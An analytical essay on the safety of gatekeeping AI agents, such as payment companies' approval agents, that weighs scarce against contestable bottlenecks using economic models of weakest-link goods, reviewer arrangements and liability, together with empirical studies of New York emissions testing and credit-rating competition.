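# Contestable and monopolistic bottlenecks in the safety of gatekeeping AI agents

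## Gatekeeping agents, and when a bottleneck is scarce

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as ordering supplies, renting computing power or moving money. Many of these tasks need another party's consent. A payment has to go through a payment company, a login through an identity service, and an app through an app store. A gatekeeper is any party, human or AI, whose refusal stops a request unless the requester finds another way through. A company that acts as a gatekeeper can let its own AI agent decide whether to approve other agents' requests, which makes that agent a gatekeeping agent.

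Suppose a payment company runs such an agent. Other firms' purchasing agents send it payment requests, which it executes or refuses. A marketing firm's agent asks it to pay a data broker for a file of customer records. The gatekeeping agent finds signs that the records are stolen and refuses. This gives the people listed in the file some protection at first, but a second payment company serves the same firms and checks much less. The marketing firm's agent sends the request there, and the broker gets the money anyway.

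If a gatekeeper's strictness protects third parties only where requesters cannot go elsewhere, then market concentration may improve safety. Had the first payment company been the only one, its refusal would have been final. Competition policy, however, mostly works against concentration. *Gatekeeper Power in the Digital Economy* (de Streel, 2022) explains that the European Union's Digital Markets Act puts obligations on large platforms to make digital markets more contestable, which roughly means easier for rivals to enter.

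There are good reasons to doubt the corollary. A sole payment company might not bother to check, or might refuse payments to firms that compete with it, and one flaw in its agent would let every bad request through. Competition can also reward strictness when the check protects the customer. If the broker were cheating the marketing firm, the firm would welcome the refusal and would be unlikely to take the request to a laxer company. It might even pay extra for the check. But the people in the stolen file are not customers of either payment company, so a check that protects them is just an obstacle to the customer, and the claim is about checks of this kind.

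### Scarce and contestable bottlenecks

A bottleneck is scarce, or monopolistic, when requests must pass through it and requesters have no good substitute. It is contestable when rivals offer another way through or could quickly offer one, however large the current gatekeeper's share. What counts as a good substitute is a matter of degree. Belgian law, which de Streel quotes, has a usable test for the related idea of economic dependence. One firm depends on another when it has no reasonably equivalent alternative within a reasonable time, on reasonable terms and at reasonable cost. A requester's switching cost is the time, money and lost business involved in moving to another gatekeeper. This is almost zero for a purchasing agent that already holds accounts with both payment companies, but may be high for one whose firm would have to open an account, pass identity checks and persuade its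 suppliers to accept a new form of payment.

Competition lawyers often build scarcity into the definition of "gatekeeper". One definition that de Streel reports covers only an intermediary controlling access to groups "that cannot be reached otherwise". The wider sense of the word leaves scarcity as a separate question, which is useful because market share is a poor measure of it. Suppose ten payment companies exist but the data broker accepts money through only one. That company is a scarce bottleneck for anyone who wants to pay the broker, even if it handles only a tenth of all payments. Economists say that a customer who uses a single provider "single-homes", and de Streel notes that a gatekeeper's power grows with the proportion of customers who do so.

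The opposite case, a company with the whole market and little power, comes from the theory of contestable markets, which William Baumol developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) defines such a market as one with absolutely free entry and absolutely costless exit. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, provided that a newcomer has no disadvantage against the incumbent in technique or in how buyers perceive its product, and can judge its prospects by the incumbent's current prices. Exit is costless if the newcomer recovers whatever it spent to enter.

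Under those conditions, if a sole seller earns more than a normal profit, a newcomer can copy the product at the same cost, charge slightly less, collect the gains before the incumbent changes its prices, and leave. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The possibility of it holds down even a sole seller's profit and forces out waste, since "any unnecessary cost, like any abnormal profit, constitutes an invitation to entry."

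Baumol's result is good news for prices and production costs, which were his subject, but it is worrying when applied to gatekeeping. To the marketing firm, an agent that examines the origin of customer records is an unnecessary cost, because it delays some payments, refuses others, and mainly benefits strangers. A newcomer that skips the check can offer the firm a better deal. The same threat of entry that protects buyers from a greedy monopolist may therefore push a careful one to weaken its checks. Safety's critics can point out that this threat also punishes false refusals, in which a gatekeeper blocks harmless requests. A payment company that turns away honest firms gives a rival the chance to serve them.

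Baumol meant perfect contestability as a benchmark and warned that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. Entering the payments market looks costly. A newcomer needs permission to operate, customers who connect their agents to it, and payees who accept its transfers, and it could resell little of this if it left. The threat of entry alone therefore probably puts little pressure on a sole payment company. An established rival would exert more pressure, since it has already covered these costs and only has to check less to compete.

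A laxer rival can undo a strict gatekeeper's work in two ways. The first is displacement, where refused requests go through the rival instead, as in the example. How much displacement occurs depends on the diversion share, the fraction of refused requests that requesters try again at a rival. The second is loosening, where the strict gatekeeper lowers its own standard to avoid losing customers. The word "only" in the claim is too strong wherever switching takes effort or money, because some requesters will give up after a refusal and their payments will not go through. The number who give up can be calculated.

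### Gates in a row and gates side by side

When there are several gatekeepers, much depends on how their contributions to safety combine. The terms for this come from the economics of public goods, which a whole community shares, such as flood protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed in 1983 that individual contributions to such a good need not simply add up. His main example, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island named Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines everyone's protection. Flood protection on Anarchia is therefore a weakest-link good. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to the original paper, states that the amount of such a good available to all equals the smallest individual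 contribution. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Varian's example, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, is a city behind several walls, where the city's defense depends only on the highest wall.

Varian applied these ideas to the reliability of computer systems and asked how much effort each party would choose if it weighed only its own benefit against its own cost. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by exceeding the least careful party, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. There are also worse equilibria, in which each party does little because the others do little. In the best-shot case, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride. When parties' costs of effort differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because each newcomer may be the new worst. When all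 parties are alike, their number makes no difference. The danger of having many gatekeepers therefore comes from the differences among them, and a hundred equally careful payment companies would be as safe as one.

If a payment must be approved by the payment company's agent, the marketing firm's bank and the broker's bank, the three gates stand in a row and any one of them can stop it. Protection for the people in the stolen file is then a best-shot good, because it depends on the judgement of the strictest gate, and a lax gate elsewhere in the row does them no harm. If the payment instead needs approval from only one of two payment companies, the gates stand side by side and protection becomes a weakest-link good, set by the laxer of the two. The name "weakest-link" is slightly misleading here, because gates in a row look more like a chain than gates side by side do.

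A new strict gatekeeper therefore adds some safety if requests must pass every gatekeeper, but almost none if they can go through a lax one instead. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a contest with this same asymmetry, in which the defending group is judged by its worst effort (the weakest-link rule) and the attacking group by its best (the best-shot rule). Purchasing agents fit the attackers' side uncomfortably well, since software can easily submit a refused request to a second and a third company.

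For harmless requests, the effects are reversed. Each extra gate in a row adds a chance of a false refusal, and a firm that wants to pay an honest supplier has to satisfy even the strictest gate. When the gates are side by side, a firm that one company wrongly refuses can try another. Anyone who argues for turning side-by-side gates into a row should also count the additional false refusals.

Neither rule holds perfectly. For gates in a row, the best-shot rule assumes that the strictest gate can spot the problem unaided. The law review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* objects to this assumption in the literature on securities fraud, because the several gatekeepers who work on a business transaction depend on one another. If the payment company sees the invoice and only the bank sees the broker's history, each may approve a payment that either would have refused had it known both facts. Varian's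 free riding also applies to gates in a row, since each gate can leave the checking to the next.

Brooks raised a different objection, to the weakest-link rule and to Anarchia itself. A careful islander doesn't have to accept the lowest dyke. He can build one around his whole property, including the inland side, at a higher cost. In payments, the equivalent would be a firm telling its bank to reject every charge that arrives through the lax company. That helps people who can foresee the danger and have an account to protect. The people whose records are in the stolen file can't protect themselves this way, so the weakest-link rule describes their position much better than a bank customer's.

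Varian also shows that, in the weakest-link case, making a party pay for every failure, however careful it was, does not in general produce the right level of effort. A standard of due care, under which a party pays only if it fell below the standard, does better, partly because it gives everyone the same target. For payment companies operating side by side, this suggests a common minimum that binds the laxest company. Extra pressure on a company that is already strict would achieve little.

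### Able to be strict, and willing to be

For decades, legal scholars studying auditors, lawyers and banks have asked whether a gatekeeper's refusal can actually prevent harm and whether the gatekeeper wants to refuse. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave the subject its name. It defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Withholding cooperation disrupts misconduct only if the wrongdoer cannot get the same cooperation from someone more compliant. A law that made the strict payment company liable for stolen-data payments, but not its rival, would raise the company's costs and disrupt very little misconduct.

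Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, sums up Kraakman's conditions for a suitable gatekeeper as efficacy, cost and incentive. The gatekeeper must be able to identify or stop misconduct before the authorities can, do so at lower cost than they would, and have its own reason to do it. Governments that turn to internet intermediaries rely heavily on the second condition, cost. MacCarthy (2010) reports the usual rationale, that the state cannot easily find wrongdoers online but intermediaries can, because they are best placed to monitor their own systems. This rationale addresses only detection. A payment company may be better than any police force at spotting a bad payment and still be unable to prevent it if the payer has an account with another company.

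*The Devolution of the Legal Profession* (Gilson, 1990) examines strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits that a company files to impose costs on an opponent rather than to vindicate a right. Lawyers can act as gatekeepers by declining to bring such suits, and Gilson asked separately whether they can detect them, whether they want the role, and whether clients will let them have it. He thought the problem lay with clients. Before any dispute arises, clients who don't know whether they will sue or be sued would all favour a ban, but once in a dispute, a particular client may want a lawyer who will file. Gilson conceded that he had no reliable data showing that lawyers ever restrained their clients in this way, so his model of the mechanism doesn't prove that a decline occurred. One remedy he considered was disclosure rules against "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an accountant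 who will approve what another would not. The equivalent in payments would be a rule that the second company learns of the first one's refusal.

A gatekeeper's willingness to prevent wrongs depends largely on who pays it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists among the system's recognised flaws that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and that they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article on large companies as enforcers, describes a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission order that required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and nothing in the order stopped Facebook from then hiring another auditor. A gatekeeper that foresees losing a client this way can loosen its standard beforehand.

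The same article describes the reverse arrangement, in which the enforcing firm is a customer or indispensable partner of the firms it polices. Regulators expect drug companies to supervise their suppliers, and oil companies to audit the operators of offshore platforms. A supplier that loses such a customer may not survive, so the commercial tie gives the enforcer power, whereas it weakens an auditor. Competing gatekeepers can be policed in a similar way by an upper gatekeeper, which is a scarce gatekeeper that they depend on and that can discipline or expel them. If both payment companies in the example had to settle their accounts through one network, and the network could expel the lax company, the marketing firm would have to get past the network as well as whichever company it used, and its second attempt could fail after all.

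A scarce gatekeeper need not fear losing customers whether it is strict or careless, so some other pressure has to make it check. Legal penalties may do this, and Huang cites the $85 million fine on the bank HSBC for inadequate monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing. But Huang also finds that penalties can backfire. If the authorities punish wrongdoers more severely but catch fewer of them, a gatekeeper has less reason to try to block misconduct, because when a wrongdoer goes undetected, so does the gatekeeper's failure. *The New Gatekeepers* also warns that badly designed enforcement by large private firms creates a wide area of unaccountable authority.

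A company's inability to stop a payment and its unwillingness to do so require different evidence and different remedies. If stolen-data payments still go through, the strict company may be refusing them only for a rival to accept them. The remedy is then to change the rival's standard or how easy the rival is to reach. Or the strict company may have stopped refusing them, and the remedy is to change what it loses by refusing. Payment totals alone are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of what each company refused and where those requests went next.

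## The arithmetic of strict and lax gatekeepers side by side

In this worked example, the strict payment company, A, has an agent that blocks 90% of harmful requests, while the lax company, B, has one that blocks 50%. All figures in the example are invented. If A is the only company, 10% of harmful requests pass. Improving its agent to block 99% would cut that to 1%, removing nine tenths of the remaining harm.

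If requesters try both companies, a harmful request fails only when A and B both block it. If their errors are independent, they both block 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of harmful requests, and 55% pass. After A's improvement, they both block 49.5%, and 50.5% pass. The improvement now removes about a twelfth of the harm, compared with nine tenths when A was alone.

Even that may be too hopeful. Suppose B's agent looks for only a few of the warning signs that A's looks for, so that B passes everything A passes. Then 50% of harmful requests get through however good A becomes. If a harmful request instead has to get past both agents, A's improvement helps as much as it did when A was alone.

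| Share of harmful requests that pass | A blocks 90% | A blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10% | 1% |
| Side by side, independent errors | 55% | 50.5% |
| Side by side, B passes everything A passes | 50% | 50% |
| In a row, independent errors | 5% | 0.5% |

A regulator that could improve only one of two side-by-side agents should choose B, the laxer one. If the agents' errors are independent, raising B from 50% to 59%, the same nine points that A gained, cuts the share that passes from 55% to 46.9%. Raising B to A's original 90% cuts it to 19%.

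### Many gatekeepers and the unilateralist's curse

With n gatekeepers side by side and independent errors, the share of harmful requests that pass is

1 − b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ,

where each b is one gatekeeper's blocking rate. A single gatekeeper that blocks nothing makes the product zero, and everything passes. But a crowd of careful gatekeepers isn't safe either. If each blocks 90%, then 19% of harmful requests get past two of them, 41% get past five and 65% get past ten. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give the limiting case: as the number of reviewers who can each accept a project grows, the probability that someone accepts it tends to one, whether the project is good or bad.

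This qualifies Varian's result that the number of equally careful parties makes no difference. Two equally careful agents can wrongly approve different requests, and a persistent requester will find the one that approves his. If both companies built their agents on the same AI model, the agents would probably share many errors. Adding more agents would then do less harm, but a request that fooled one would fool the rest.

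The formula also describes the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can launch an initiative that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the initiative's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each of N members has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, each member errs about 16% of the time, and the probability reaches about half with only four members.

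Everyone in that model wants what is best for all, so the problem would remain even if no payment company cared about profit. As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each member ask what the initiative is worth assuming everyone else has rejected it, because the member's own decision matters only in that case. In their example, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of two members should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1, measured in standard deviations of the initiative's value. A gatekeeping agent whose requesters can go elsewhere should likewise be more cautious than a sole gatekeeper. But this advice is of little use to a company that earns money by approving requests, and it requires the agent to guess what its rivals would do.

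Telling B that A has refused a request would work better than leaving B to guess. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful and that A wrongly refuses 4% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, A then refuses 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so almost one in five of the requests it refuses is harmful. If B knew about the refusals, it could check those requests more closely and treat the rest as usual. This arithmetic is behind Gilson's suggestion of disclosure rules against opinion shopping.

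Unilateral action has a better record than the name "curse" implies. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done more good than harm in the past, because mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right when their peers were wrong. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case mainly on this concession. In payments, the equivalent of a maverick is a company that accepts an honest firm's request after everyone else has wrongly refused it.

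### What false refusals cost

Sah and Stiglitz compare two arrangements of fallible reviewers. In a "polyarchy", which corresponds to gates side by side, either of two reviewers can accept a project. In a "hierarchy", which corresponds to gates in a row, both must accept it. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones. The two arrangements differ only on projects that split the reviewers, so the choice between them depends only on those projects.

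Suppose that B wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and A, as before, 4%. If their errors are again independent, then among 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, the two companies disagree about 50 harmful requests and about 487 harmless ones. All of these get through when the gates are side by side, and none do when the gates are in a row. Putting the gates in a row therefore stops 50 more harmful payments but blocks about 487 more honest ones, so it is worth doing only if a harmful payment causes at least about ten times as much damage as a false refusal. That seems likely for a file of stolen customer records but probably isn't true for a small overcharge.

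*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) shows that requiring more approvals in a committee of fixed size reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. A mixed arrangement can do better. Sah and Stiglitz consider m separate units, each with n reviewers who must all approve in turn, where approval by any one unit is enough. If each reviewer independently accepts a given kind of project with probability p, the whole system accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

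If two rival payment companies each run two independent checks in a row, and every check is as good as A's original agent, harmful requests pass about 2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single check, and false refusals fall from 4% to 0.6%. A market with competing gatekeepers can therefore beat a sole gatekeeper on both kinds of error, provided that every competitor is strict and the checks are independent. But it has to pay for up to four checks instead of one, and Sah and Stiglitz say this cost is what prevents perfect screening.

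### Requesters who give up

So far every refused requester has tried the other company. In practice only a fraction will. Let d be the diversion share and b the rival's blocking rate. When A starts to refuse a harmful request that it used to approve, the requester goes to B with probability d, and B lets the request through with probability 1 − b. The share of A's new refusals that truly prevent a harmful payment is therefore

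1 − d(1 − b).

If everyone A refuses tries again with B and B blocks nothing, then d = 1 and b = 0, and A's extra strictness prevents nothing. If 30% try again and B blocks half of what it sees, the share of A's extra refusals that remain effective is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If switching is difficult, A can therefore preserve most of its protection without a monopoly.

The blocking rate b in this formula has to be B's rate on the requests that A has newly refused, because B's overall rate can be misleading. If B passes everything that A used to pass, it passes all of A's new refusals, so b is zero for them even though B blocks half of all harmful requests. As A improves, the bad requests it newly catches get subtler, and a crude rival is unlikely to catch those.

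Automation will probably raise d, and the number of rivals matters more when d is high. Suppose a requester meets one lax rival after another, each with b = 0.5, and carries on after each refusal with probability d. When d is 0.3, going from one rival to an unlimited supply lowers the share prevented only from 0.85 to about 0.82. When d is 0.9, the same change lowers it from 0.55 to about 0.18.

### What strictness costs the gatekeeper

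All of this assumes A's standard is fixed, but A may loosen it. Suppose there are 100 clients, and each brings the company that serves it a margin of 10 before the cost of checking, which is 2 per client. Each company starts with 50 clients, and a strict company loses a fifth of its clients to a lax rival.

| | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 400 | 400 |
| A strict, B lax | 320 | 600 |
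| Both lax | 500 | 500 |

A earns more by being lax whatever B does: 600 instead of 400 if B is strict, and 500 instead of 320 if B is lax. Each company earns 100 more when both are lax than when both are strict, so the situation differs from the prisoner's dilemma it resembles, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The people in the stolen file bear the loss. If A and B tried to agree on a common standard, they would probably agree not to check.

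Liability could change their minds. Let L be the amount that a lax company expects to pay per client for the harm it lets through, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For simplicity, we assume that a strict company pays nothing.

| Gatekeeper's situation | Earnings if strict | Earnings if lax | Strictness pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, captive clients | 800 | 1,000 − 100L | 2 |
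| One rival, which is strict | 400 | 600 − 60L | 3.33 |
| One rival, which is lax | 320 | 500 − 50L | 3.6 |
| Alone, but would lose a fifth of its clients to an entrant | 640 | 1,000 − 100L | 3.6 |

When L is below 2, nobody has a reason to check. Between 2 and 3.33, the two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 3, for example, they earn 400 each if both are strict and 350 each if both are lax, but a company that loosens alone earns 420. Both companies in this range would welcome a standard that bound them equally, so a regulator or an upper gatekeeper could impose one with little resistance. Between 3.33 and 3.6, each company does best by copying the other, so the market can settle with both strict or both lax. Both can stay strict, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Above 3.6, each company earns more by being strict, whatever its rival does.

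A sole gatekeeper that could lose clients to an entrant needs as much liability to make strict checking worthwhile as a company with a lax rival. In both cases the threshold is c + s(m − c), where m is the margin, c is the cost of checking and s is the share of clients that strictness drives away. If clients are captive, s is zero and the threshold is just c.

Cheaper checks, which AI agents may well provide, therefore help a captive market much more than a contested one. If the cost of checking fell from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 2 to 0.5 in a captive market, but only from 3.6 to 2.4 in a contested one. Most of the cost of strictness in a contested market is lost business, which better software reduces only if it also reduces delays and false refusals. Companies have even more reason to loosen their checks when they have more rivals. If a lax company could take a fifth of the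 clients of each of nine strict rivals, L would have to be about 7.1 for all ten to stay strict.

So a captive market lowers the price of strictness, in this example from 3.6 to 2, but it doesn't give the company a reason to be strict. Without liability, a sole company saves 200 by not checking, and there is no stricter company that might protect the people in the stolen file. Even a monopolist may therefore need to face gatekeeper liability as Kraakman defined it.

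### Who chooses the gatekeeper, and who bears the harm

The worked example assumes that clients dislike the check. Suppose instead that it protects them, so that a strict company takes a fifth of a lax rival's clients and can charge 1 more per client without losing them. Against a lax rival, a company earns 60 × 9 = 540 if it is strict and 500 if it is lax. Against a strict rival, it earns 50 × 9 = 450 if it is strict and 400 if it is lax. Being strict is more profitable in both cases, even without liability, so competition spreads strictness.

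The party that chooses the gatekeeper can also depend partly on the party that bears the harm. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study owners of an idea who choose among more or less independent certifiers to persuade potential users of its worth. The users bear the risk, but the owner needs them to believe the certificate, so choosing the friendliest certifier may defeat the purpose. The people in the stolen file have no such influence over the marketing firm, because it doesn't need to persuade them of anything.

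Even where clients want the check, a sole gatekeeper may provide too much or too little of it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traces this to prices not reflecting how much quality matters to customers who are in no danger of leaving. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, explain that a monopolist sets quality to suit the marginal customer, who is just willing to buy, whereas a planner who cared about everyone would look at the average customer.

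Suppose a payment company with no competitors has 80 loyal clients who would each pay 4 for a fraud check that costs 2, and 20 wavering clients who would each pay only 1. If it charges everyone the same price and wants to keep the wavering clients, it can raise that price by at most 1, so it leaves out the check even though the average client values it at 3.4. If the two valuations are swapped, it may add the check even though it costs 2 and the average client values it at only 1.6. A monopolist can therefore be too strict as well as too lax. However, Amir and colleagues find that when a regulator fixes the price, the monopolist always provides less quality than would be best for society.

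None of this accounts for the people in the stolen file. Neither the marginal client nor the average one pays for those people's safety, so a regulator that fully corrected Spence's problem would still leave them out unless it counted them separately.

*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) reports Lizzeri's 1999 finding that a monopolistic certifier, which vouches for the quality of products, may do best by revealing almost no information about the products it examines. That result comes from a static model in which producers cannot change their quality. Where producers have to invest in quality, the certifier must reveal something to give them a reason to do so. Still, the static model shows that a sole gatekeeper may have little incentive to share information even when it can.

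### When competition does not breed misconduct

Both crowded and concentrated markets have produced scandals. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, points to British firms that missold mortgage default insurance in a market with 6,619 active firms, and to misconduct over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate set by a panel of 7 to 18 banks. He uses a model to try to explain how both can happen. Firms announce their prices, and customers choose among the firms. Each firm then privately decides how much extra profit to make through misconduct, weighing that profit against its owner's dislike of doing harm and a penalty that takes a share of all its profits.

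When a new firm enters and takes some customers away, the extra profit, the owner's qualms and the penalty all shrink in proportion, so misconduct per customer stays the same if prices don't change. This contradicts the economist Andrei Shleifer's influential 2004 suggestion that ethical behaviour may decline as competition reduces incomes. In Thanassoulis's model, entry affects misconduct through the profit margin, because a penalty that takes a share of profits is smaller when margins are thin. In a mass market, where customers see rival products as similar, entry lowers prices and increases misconduct. In a niche market, firms respond to entry by raising prices for the devoted customers who remain, so margins and the penalty grow and misconduct falls.

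Customers' foresight prevents misconduct entirely when the harm to a customer per unit of the firm's gain, multiplied by the share of customers who anticipate it, is at least 2. For example, if each unit the firm gains harms the customer by 3 units and 70% of customers anticipate this, the product is 2.1, and no misconduct occurs because those customers distrust low prices.

Thanassoulis also considers misconduct that people find instinctively revolting. In his model, the owner's disgust is equally strong however small the offence. A market with many small firms therefore avoids such misconduct, because no firm can gain enough to outweigh its owner's disgust. He conjectures that money laundering is one example. If so, a payments market with many small firms would stay free of it. It is unclear whether an owner feels the same disgust when the misconduct is a line in an agent's settings.

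A strict firm can even make its rival behave better. In a two-firm version of the model, a firm whose owner becomes more ethical raises its prices, and some of its customers move to the other firm. In a mass market, the other firm then raises its own prices. Its larger margin makes the penalty a stronger deterrent, so it misbehaves less. But customers in Thanassoulis's model cannot see misconduct when they choose a firm, so they never pick one for being lax. The marketing firm, by contrast, learns which payment company is lax as soon as one refuses its request and the other accepts it.

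## Competition among inspectors: emissions tests and credit ratings

Garages that test car emissions and agencies that rate bonds are both gatekeepers whose customers usually want a favourable answer. Drivers want their cars to pass, and companies that borrow money want high ratings. Economists have used the large records from both trades to study whether inspectors loosen their standards when they have more rivals.

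### Emissions tests in New York

Many US states require cars to pass emissions tests, and most of them license private businesses, such as repair shops, dealers and filling stations, to do the testing. The test brings in little money, but a satisfied driver may come back for repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200 a year, and about half of a typical repair bill is gross profit. A garage therefore has a reason to pass a car that should fail, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage the driver uses.

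In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests carried out by 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting the other test facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one, and found an average of 1.6. They couldn't observe leniency directly, so they inferred it from pass rates, adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for area and year. If similar cars pass more often at facilities with more competitors nearby, some of those facilities are probably passing cars that should fail.

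Overall, 93% of cars passed, and each additional neighbour raised the chance of passing by 0.089 percentage points. Most cars are clean enough to pass anywhere, so this increase is better compared with the 7% that failed. One more neighbour turned a little over one in a hundred failures into a pass. The first neighbour probably had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth.

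Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had a competitor within two blocks. That is about 2% of the roughly two million recorded failures. They equate the resulting pollution to that of a million extra cars, but this assumes that the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest 1% on the road.

Pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbours at the 442 facilities that test only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and so have no customers to lose. Nor did they rise with competition for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. These results count against other explanations for the higher pass rates in crowded areas, such as cars in better condition or mechanics learning tricks from each other.

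The effect also nearly vanished for cars from model year 2001 onwards, which are harder to pass dishonestly. Before a test, a mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this resets several indicators that show "ready" again only after a lot of driving. The rules let a car from 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators unready, but a newer car with only one. This slightly stricter limit seems to have removed most of the leniency that competition caused.

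Failing a test made drivers 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and garages with more rivals were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This loss of business pushes a gatekeeper to loosen its standards. The figures don't give the diversion share, because measuring that would require following each failed car to its next test.

New garages were most lenient, relative to established ones, where they had the most competitors nearby. With no neighbour nearby, a garage in its first year had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established garages did. But each neighbour raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.22 percentage points more than it raised an established garage's, so on these figures new garages were more lenient than established ones once they had more than four neighbours.

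Newcomers had few other ways to attract drivers. New York fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so they couldn't offer discounts. About three quarters of them stopped testing within two years. Bennett and colleagues limit their conclusion about entry to markets with restricted prices. A new payment company could lower its fees instead of loosening its checks, but it could also do both.

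Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition causes leniency, because garages choose where to open. A garage with no rival within two blocks is also not a scarce bottleneck, since its customers can drive further. The study therefore compares more contestable markets with less contestable ones, and may understate the effect of a true monopoly. But earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. If the rate is similar for the newer test, most of the leniency has little to do with having one more rival nearby.

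New York's motor vehicle department is an upper gatekeeper, because no garage can test cars without its licence. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended 109. The power to expel garages evidently didn't cancel the effect of competition, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a passing car should have failed.

### Fitch's growth and its rivals' ratings

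A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower already in default. The borrower usually pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only "investment-grade" bonds, those rated BBB− or better, so an agency that gives a lower rating shuts the borrower out of part of the market.

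Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit rating in the United States. Their smaller rival Fitch expanded from 1997 on, partly through acquisitions, and its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to test whether competition lowers standards. Between the first and second halves of their 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in one large group of transport companies. If competition does lower standards, Moody's and S&P should have become more lenient towards industries like real estate than towards industries like transport.

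A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with an average increase of 0.19 steps in firms' ratings, as if about one firm in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine, and for individual bonds it was about one in 17. Fitch might have moved into industries where ratings were rising, so they also ran the analysis using only the growth that its 1995 shares would have predicted. The effects were much larger, but they caution against relying too much on the exact size.

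The ratings became less informative as well as higher. Higher ratings alone would do little harm if every investor knew how much to discount them. Investors demand a higher return, or yield, on bonds they consider riskier, so better ratings should go with lower yields. This link was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile) than where it was low (the 25th).

The ability of ratings to predict defaults declined more. Where Fitch's share was low (about 13%), companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high (about 31%). The comparison rests on fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two thirds when Becker and Milbourn controlled for information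 in firms' accounts.

Becker and Milbourn measured a loosening of ratings by Moody's and S&P as Fitch grew. Displacement explains almost none of it, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay them. A borrower can therefore add Fitch's rating but can't get rid of theirs.

### How competition can devalue a reputation

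Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that agencies stay honest to protect their future profits, which competition reduces. An agency that gives a borrower too high a rating gains immediately. It may lose later if the borrower defaults and investors stop trusting its ratings, but that loss is distant and uncertain because many bonds take 10 or even 20 years to mature.

Let g be a rating agency's gain from inflating ratings, V the future profit from a good reputation, and q the chance that inflation destroys that reputation. Honesty is more profitable if qV is greater than g. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 100, q is 10% and g is 6. Inflating gains the agency 6 but costs it 10 in expected future profit, so it stays honest. If a new rival takes half of the future profit, V falls to 50 and the expected loss falls to 5, so inflating becomes more profitable. This can happen even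 if the rival is honest.

The argument assumes that g, the gain from inflating a rating, doesn't fall along with V. If the rival also halved g, to 3, honesty would still be more profitable, much as misconduct per customer stays the same in Thanassoulis's model when a new firm takes customers without changing prices. In practice a rival may well raise g, because an agency has more reason to please a borrower that can go elsewhere. Reputation is a deterrent here, as legal liability is in the payments example, but competition can weaken it.

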